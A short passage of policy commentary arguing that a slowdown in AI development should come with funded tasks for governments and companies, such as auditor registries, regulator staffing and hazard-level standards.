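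Slowing down also achieves little if institutions waste the time. A six-month pause would be too short to complete California's auditor registry, which is still two years away, or to give the EU's national authorities the staff they lack. It could be long enough for experts to write hazard levels on Kelly's timetable, or for an outside team to finish a long study before the next training run. A slowdown should therefore come with a list of tasks for governments and companies, and money to complete them. Companies could reasonably complain if they waited and the regulator did nothing.
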